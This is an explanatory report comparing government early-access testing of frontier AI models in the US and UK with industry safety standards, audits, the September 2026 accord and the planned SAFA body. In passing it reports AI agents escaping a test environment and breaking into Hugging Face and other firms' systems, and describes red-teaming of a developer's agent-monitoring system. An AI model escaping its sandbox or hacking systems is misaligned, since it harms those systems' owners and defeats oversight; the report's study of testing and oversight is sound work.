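# Government early access to frontier AI models, and why it is kept separate from industry safety standards

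## What early access is, and how it differs from standards, audits and attestation

In AI policy, early access means that a government agency can test an AI model before the public can use it. Several of the companies that build the most capable models give this access to government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The same companies also write their own safety rules, bring in outsiders to check whether they follow those rules, and sign statements about what they have done. Government testers use early access to find out what a new model can do, while auditors check whether a company did what it promised or what a rule requires. Either can do this work without the other, though people often call all of these activities "testing" or "oversight".

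The main American tester is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name used in this report. It has since been renamed again, and its official page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits an executive order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks. In May 2025,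 Lutnick said of AI models, "We're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

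### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a frontier model when Anthropic released it in September 2025.

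That release also gives a clear example of early access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to evaluate the model. Only AISI's work was early access in the sense used here, because only AISI is part of a government.

A safety standard is a written rule for how developers should test, secure or release models, against which somebody can check them. For example, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Looser guidance can serve the same purpose once a company agrees to follow it. In October 2026, CAISI and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response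 in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing, including "Notify Government". CAISI therefore helps industry write voluntary standards as well as testing models itself.

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against a standard. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules, which include publishing a safety framework.

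An attestation is a signed statement, by a developer or an assessor, that some stated condition holds. A company's management might sign a letter confirming that it ran a given set of tests before releasing a model. Brundage and colleagues list such letters, which auditors call written representations, among the things an auditor may collect. An attestation is often one ingredient of an audit. Alone it is weak evidence if the signer is the company in question. (Engineers also use the word for cryptographically signed evidence that a computer chip produces about its own configuration, which is a different matter.)

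The same paper has the most careful definition of an audit in this field. In "frontier AI auditing", a third party verifies specific claims a developer makes about safety and security, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation is included because a company could otherwise limit itself to trivial claims. The paper's example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without learning much.

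An audit of this kind covers the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally, and who decides on a release. Brundage and colleagues insist on this breadth because a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. They also grade audits on four assurance levels. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Readers therefore learn little from the news that a company has "passed an audit" unless they also know the level and the standard.

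| | Early access | Safety standard | Audit | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Government testers | Nobody, until a developer, auditor or regulator applies it | An outside firm or nonprofit | The signer, who may be the developer |
| What they are given | The model in some form, perhaps with documents and staff time | Nothing; it is a text | Non-public records, systems and interviews, sometimes the model | Whatever the signer already holds or has examined |
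| When | Before public release | It applies for as long as it is in force | At intervals, or after a release or incident | On the date of signature |
| Against what criterion | No agreed pass mark; testers compare with people and earlier models | It is the criterion | A standard, a law or the company's own policy | The condition named in the statement |
| Who sees the result | The developer and the government; the public sees part at most | Anyone, if its writers publish it | Company leaders in full; outsiders often get a summary | Whoever asked for it, sometimes the public |
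| What follows from a bad one | The developer decides, unless a law or contract adds more | Nothing until somebody checks | Repairs, and possibly penalties or lost business | A refusal to sign, or possible liability for a false statement |

### Access without a pass mark, and audits without access

Government testing started before anyone had agreed what score a model needed to count as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI judged the science "too nascent" for its evaluations to serve as certification. It had begun to look for capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that should trigger action if a test finds them, and wrote that developers and evaluators still needed a shared framework for these.

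A tester can report results without setting a pass mark. AISI gave its tasks to people (experts or novices, depending on the risk) and to publicly available models, and used their scores as baselines. It could then tell a developer or a minister that a new model was level with an expert at some task, or well ahead of the previous model. Such comparisons are useful to someone who must prepare defences, but deciding whether the company should release the model takes further judgement.

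That account dates from AISI's first year or so, but the institute's position on this point has changed less than one might expect. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it hopes to help establish best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", and that it does not wish to mandate requirements. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI even as they repeated their objection that AISI and CAISI do not test in a standardised way.

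Test findings can lead to fixes even when no rule requires them. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and CAISI identified safety issues in testing before release, and the developers then addressed them. In those cases, the developers wanted, or were at least willing, to fix the problems.

Conversely, a company can pass an audit even though no official has seen its new model. An auditor can check a company against its own policy, and that policy may not require outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy, which provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". A company could follow either provision and still release a model that only its own staff had tested.

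Passing an audit also doesn't ensure that officials get early access to later models. Suppose an auditor correctly finds in March that a company complies with every rule on the list, and in June the company releases a new model without first offering it to CAISI or AISI. The company may have broken no promise. An auditor with a broader standard could catch this if the standard required early access, but whoever wrote the standard would have to choose to include that duty. Early access has limits too, since testers might spend a month with a model and learn nothing about whether the company guards it properly.

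### What a tester can be given

The phrase "early access" does not specify what the agency receives. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy of outside testing separates three things that a developer can grant more or less of: access to the model, information about it, and time. The US agreements and the executive order of June 2026 have their own terms, so the phrase alone does not establish what form of access they involve.

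In the simplest form of access, called black-box access, the tester sends questions through an interface and reads the model's answers. This is enough to discover many dangerous abilities and to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But failures are hard to interpret. If a model declines to help with a pathogen, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. Some developers also show testers the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, which helps to distinguish the two. Testers who have to wait for the public version learn less, because its safeguards hide what the model can do and limits on the number of queries may leave them with too few results for sound statistics.

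A version with safeguards reduced removes much of the ambiguity. Developers call a model that does not refuse requests "helpful-only". AISI asks for this version alongside the one the public will get, with the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, and compare the two versions to see how much the safeguards achieve. AISI also asks to fine-tune models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples, such as questions and answers in the field under test. Even with these methods, AISI thought it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the limit of a model's abilities.

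Deeper access lets testers examine the model's internals. With grey-box access, they might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy than counting right and wrong answers. White-box access extends to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and to the signals that pass through the model as it runs. Testers can use these to probe for weaknesses that questions alone would miss. Each step increases the developer's risk. An outsider can infer a model's size and design from word probabilities, and a thief who obtained the weights would have the model itself. A controlled interface can reduce this risk by letting testers run some internal analyses without handling the weights directly.

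The access labels are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues allow chain of thought under black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. The EU Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. The taxonomy is meant to fill this gap with three levels, ranging from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An agreement that names a level without listing what it includes would leave much open to dispute.

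Outside testers can learn things from a developer's documents and staff that they can't learn by querying its models. The developer's own test results help them calibrate theirs, and may expose something the company forgot to test. Records of computing use, board minutes and interviews provide evidence of the company's conduct, which queries cannot reveal. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the company Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits in their paper on embedded assessments. Neither visit was early access, since neither group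 is a government agency, but both illustrate that having one form of access does not guarantee another.

The length of access limits how much testing can be done. In its early account, AISI described three tiers of testing. Light automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard testing, which adds manual work and attempts to draw out hidden abilities, took one to two weeks. The most thorough testing, which involved outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, took several weeks. By that timetable, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been enough to run the light tests but not to check and write them up in the usual way. AISI prepares its experiments and draft reports in advance to save days. It had also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, though it said that how similar a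 proxy has to be was an open scientific question.

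## How the US government gets models before release

American officials can get access to an unreleased model by two routes. Since 2024, CAISI has signed agreements with individual developers and tested their models for several kinds of danger. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate review for models that are especially good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, has the leading technical role in that review. Both arrangements are voluntary, and nothing in the published texts prevents a company from putting the same model through both.

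### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, dated 29 August 2024, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

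NIST said these agreements built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order and on promises leading developers had made to his administration. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The agreements outlasted it, which suggests they depended less on the order than on the companies' willingness to keep sharing models.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't identify the clauses that changed. In 2024 officials wrote mainly about safety research and reducing risk, but in 2026 they wrote about national security, "voluntary product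 improvements" and the state of international competition in AI. The same tests can serve all of these purposes, but a government that wants to compare American models with Chinese ones has a reason to test a new model even if nobody suspects it of being dangerous.

The May announcement also has the fullest official description of what the agreements allow. CAISI can test a model before its public release and assess it again afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST doesn't say how often, and CAISI may sometimes get only the version that the public will get.

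The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret test questions, such as questions about weapons. CAISI's own job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so classified testing is probably most useful when experts from other agencies take part.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before launch. NIST gives it directly after a sentence that covers tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and doesn't break it down. A model that CAISI tested twice might also count twice. The evaluations of unreleased models do show that some companies shared models CAISI could not have tested using public products alone.

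Neither announcement gives a minimum number of days for testing or explains what happens if a company releases a model without first offering it for testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, finds two other weaknesses in the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI: they didn't provide for public transparency about the testing, and they didn't include all the frontier companies. The three new agreements added more companies. On transparency, the May announcement promises "a clear understanding in government" of what AI can do, but makes no similar promise to the public.

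### The agencies that test alongside CAISI

CAISI's staff know how to evaluate AI models, but they can't be experts on every weapon a model might help someone build or every network it might help someone attack. The US AI Safety Institute therefore formed an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members can join evaluations, and they regularly give feedback on them.

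NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March slide deck, lists CAISI as the chair. The other members were the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), and Homeland Security. Homeland Security's membership includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health can judge whether a model's answers about biology are correct. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than 10 agencies.

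Some of the test material comes from outside government. The same slides describe research agreements that give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which are test tasks that their owners keep off the internet. A model is less likely to have been trained on these tasks, so a high score is better evidence of real ability. CAISI's partners include METR, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities.

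The slides call CAISI the "central hub" for testing within the government. That matches the agreements, under which the NSA sits on a taskforce that CAISI chairs. It fits less well with the June order, under which the NSA makes the key technical decision and the Commerce Department is one of several parties to be consulted.

CAISI's place in the government may also be shifting. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that officials at the centre had recently received requests to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The five companies signed their agreements with a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, but informal reporting could bring White House staff closer to the testing without changing those agreements.

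### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about defending computer systems. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 sets up the review of new models.

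A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is useful to attackers and defenders alike. If banks and power companies can use it before criminals can, they have a chance to find and fix their own flaws. The Congressional Research Service compares this with how governments treat sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses.

This also explains why officials are to measure only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI, which has a wider remit, could still test it under an agreement with the developer.

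#### Who designs the review

The order puts three officials in charge of designing the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the CISA director). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the NIST director).

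The order doesn't name CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that Trump's team had rejected, and finds that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

The officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for companies.

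#### How a model becomes "covered"

The benchmarking process is meant to measure how good a model is at cyber operations and set the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.

In the order, the words "such a determination" follow a clause about where to set the threshold. Read strictly, the order has the NSA director set the threshold but names nobody to decide whether a given model meets it. Since the NSA sets the threshold, the drafters probably meant it to make that decision too.

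Developers can't look up the threshold, because the process is classified. The framework is supposed to let them "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model still under development will be covered, and officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". But the order doesn't require developers to ask, and section 3 contains no procedure for bringing an excellent hacking model into the review if its developer never contacts the government.

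#### The 30 days

Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". These are selected organisations that get the model ahead of the public, and the word "other" implies that the government is one of them. Short accounts of the order are often vague about what the 30 days come before. For instance, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes them as coming before the developer releases the model "more broadly".

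Public release comes after partner access, and the order doesn't set a date for it. If a company gave the government 30 days alone with a model, then let partners use it for another six weeks before selling it to everyone, the government would have the model over ten weeks before the public did. But the order says "up to" 30 days, so offering only four days would also fit its wording.

According to BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. By AISI's early timetable, 14 days is about enough for standard testing, and 30 days is enough for at least part of the most thorough testing. Ninety days would have let testers repeat that work after the developer had made fixes.

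#### The trusted partners

The developer and the government are to choose the partners together. The stated aims are to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not list the partners or set criteria for choosing them. Operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, since Section 2 directs CISA to make it easier for them to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

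This part of the review goes beyond learning about a model through testing, because a government that helps to pick the partners also has a say in which organisations can use a commercial product first. Developers may well find this harder to accept than a month of tests, particularly if their own best customers have to wait.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Those officials would use the models for their own work, so this isn't early access for testing. But the NSA has a role under both documents, so a company that hands over an unreleased model for testing has good reason to ask for a written limit on other uses. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure but leaves their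 content to the framework.

#### What the order does not authorise

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority to make companies wait for approval.

The disclaimer covers only section 3, though. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an official who wanted to block a release could look for authority in other laws. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so if officials leaked a company's secrets, the company would have to rely on a contract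 or an existing law.

According to the same briefing, the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the testing period is too short. The briefing also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. How serious these risks are depends on terms that Trump left to be set in the framework.

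### The August framework

Officials negotiated the framework with companies over the summer. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story from 1 July, describes talks about benchmarks, timelines and who could access advanced models. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face.

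On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests that would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House had not disclosed the framework document or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it declined to reveal who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

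Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that the framework concentrates on the top models from US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

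The June order doesn't include this exemption. It sets its threshold by what a model can do, regardless of how a company releases it. There is a practical case for the exemption while open models remain less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note they were in August, because few open models would reach a high threshold. If one did, the exemption would be hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

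CAISI examines some open models after they are released, which is too late to give defenders a head start. For example, NIST lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

It is less clear which companies agreed to the framework. Anthropic was invited to a 4 August White House meeting about the tests, and Rozen cites a report in The Information that OpenAI and Google were too. Dahlkamp and colleagues confirm that staff from top technology companies met officials that day to review the framework, but neither report identifies a company that had accepted its terms. A company's agreement with CAISI doesn't show that it accepted them either, because CAISI made those agreements before Trump signed the order.

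The text was still secret in the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had not published it. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the framework as "still-unreleased" and reported that two Democratic senators had written to officials to ask about the industry's influence on it. There is no sign that the White House has released the text since.

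### A model's path from notice to release

An invented case helps show how much of the process is public. Suppose an American company has a new closed model that is very good at hacking. The company has an agreement with CAISI, has joined the August framework, and wants to give the model to trusted partners on 1 December 2026. Under the order, a full 30-day access period would then start on 1 November. The earlier dates in the table are guesses at how much time a careful company would allow.

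"Documented" means an official text provides for the step, "reported" means journalists learned of it from people involved, and "unknown" means the answer is in unpublished or classified terms.

| Date | Step | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | The company tells officials that the model is coming and asks whether it will be covered | Documented as an option in the order. Unknown: how much notice the framework asks for |
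| September | Officials confirm that the framework applies to a closed model from a leading US developer | Reported by Dahlkamp and colleagues |
| October | The government runs its classified cyber benchmark and compares the result with the NSA's threshold | Documented. Unknown: the tasks, the threshold and how long this takes |
| 1 November | The government's access period begins | Documented, with a maximum of 30 days. Unknown: whether testers get a version without safeguards |
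| November | CAISI tests the model for other dangers, perhaps with help from TRAINS members | Documented as possible under the agreements. Unknown: whether CAISI and the NSA share results |
| Late November | Officials give the company their findings | Documented only as sharing "as appropriate". Unknown: the form of the report |
| By 30 November | The company and the government choose trusted partners | Documented. Unknown: the criteria |
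| 1 December | The partners receive the model | Documented |
| A later date | The company releases the model to the public | Documented that section 3 authorises no approval requirement. Unknown: whether the framework sets a waiting period |
| After release | CAISI tests the public version | Documented as possible under the agreements |

Conversations like the one in the first row do happen. In the last week of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House to discuss the voluntary tests and the company's upcoming models, a company spokesperson told Rozen.

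If the model instead scored below the benchmark's threshold in October, the review under the order would end there, and only the company's agreement with CAISI would still apply. The company could then release the model to the public whenever it liked.

Suppose instead that the model is covered, and that on 25 November testers find it can break into a widely used banking system. Section 3 doesn't let the testers postpone the release to partners. The company could delay the release, add safeguards, or give the banks the model sooner so they can fix the flaw. It might have promised in the framework to wait in such a case, but the public can't check.

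## The industry's own standards and auditors

Government testing largely does not examine a company's own conduct, and developers have started arranging outside checks on it themselves. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, and three of them are planning a standards body. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought in outside assessors to work alongside their staff.

### The September accord

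On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document on how developers should control frontier models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

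The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out as follows:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
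- **Internal checks.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **External audit.** An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure the company fixes what they find.

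The language about hacking follows several accidents. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access by its models, and OpenAI and then Meta had also disclosed incidents.

One of those incidents also shows why a company might need more than an internal team. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the accord, an outside auditor could take such concerns to the board committee even if managers had dismissed them, but only if the auditor had talked to people who knew about them.

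Nobody has announced a way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after bad actors, but catching people who misuse a model is different from dealing with a developer that skips its audit.

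The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. A company that broke its word would embarrass itself in front of the president and the five other signatories. That prospect may deter companies while the White House is paying attention, but only weakly afterwards.

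None of the commitments in Mascellino's summary would give a government agency access to a model. A company might try to count CAISI's tests as the work of an outside "evaluator", but they would be a poor match because CAISI measures what a model can do, while the accord calls for checks on whether the company's controls work.

The two channels also have different members. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but had no CAISI agreement as of May, while Microsoft had one and did not sign.

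### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates in it. On 3 December 2026, the White House published a set of deadlines that the six companies had agreed at a meeting with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments (and names Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI). They line up with the accord's four layers like this:

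| Part of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | |
| External audit | Hire an external auditor | |
| Board oversight | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

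The pledges remain voluntary, but their dates make them easier to follow up on. In January, a journalist or a senator can ask each company who its auditor is and where to find its roadmap.

However, each company has to hire an auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor that starts in December may well help draft those standards, and would then be checking its own work.

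The standards are also internal, so the six companies could set six different minimums. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all five commitments, and its board committee could hold its January meeting, before any outside auditor had reported a finding.

### The plan for a standards body

A common rulebook would deal with the problem of six different minimums. On 24 September, five days before the signing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body "without government oversight", tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December it still appeared to be at the planning stage.

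The companies had wanted the government involved. The idea grew from a July proposal by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis for a US-led standards body. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, states that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. According to the same account, officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, though both explanations could be true.

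#### What SAFA would standardise

SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release. Outside testers now get only the access and time each developer chooses to offer, so a common rule could improve testing if it set a minimum for both.

It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Without a common definition of an incident, outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports four incidents has worse controls than one that reports a single incident, or is more candid.

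Another job would be to specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. An auditor can do little with a promise to test a model "as appropriate", but could check compliance with a rule that specified which tests a company must run and when.

Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations they work for. The accord calls for external auditors but doesn't list the qualifications they need, so setting them may be the most useful thing SAFA could do for the six signatories.

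SAFA would have to decide which models this applies to, and it plans to write its own standards and benchmarks to do so. The United States could then have two thresholds for the most capable models, and a model might meet only one of them. The NSA's threshold is classified and concerns only hacking, while SAFA's could be public and broader.

#### Whether SAFA would run tests itself

The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models' safety and capabilities directly, as CAISI does now. According to 李, some members think CAISI may not have the resources for the increasingly complicated tests frontier models need, and they want more tests to supplement CAISI's. Nobody has decided how the two would divide the work, or whether they would overlap.

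If SAFA only writes rules, government testing and industry standards stay fairly distinct. If it also tests, a developer could have two sets of results for the same model, one from a government agency and one from a body the developer helped found. The extra tests might catch something CAISI missed, but they might also give a busy company an excuse to offer CAISI less time.

Some of the people being considered for SAFA already have ties to both government and the AI industry. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI policy until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).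 The working group had not yet formally approached everyone on its list, so the eventual staff could be quite different.

#### Members and powers

The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would have no such supervisor under the current plan, and its founders haven't said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Because the founders are rivals writing rules together, they would have to stay within competition law.

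Membership is just as unsettled. The planners don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although a developer could be included later if one of its models reached SAFA's threshold. Some people in the industry worry that the standards, written by three leading companies, would become a barrier to entry and be hardest on competitors who had no part in drafting them.

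A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

SAFA may also have a rival, because the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings would include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which is among SAFA's founders. If both groups go ahead, SAFA's three founders will be writing standards in two places, and could have trouble getting Meta, Nvidia and xAI to accept SAFA's version.

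### Assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff the access of embedded assessors. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works within a company for an extended period, with access closer to an employee's than a visitor's. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

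Such an arrangement should let assessors see things they would miss on a short visit, like METR's six days at OpenAI in the summer. An assessor who stays for months can watch the company make a decision, ask another question after a bad answer, and notice when staff stop following a procedure.

METR's staff can publish what they find. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so "independent evaluator" can mean quite different levels of access and freedom to publish, even at one company.

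OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The limits on scope could matter more than the redactions. Using four assessors gives OpenAI a wider range of skills, but all four could miss a problem that none was assigned to examine. A reader of any one report would need to know what was outside its scope.

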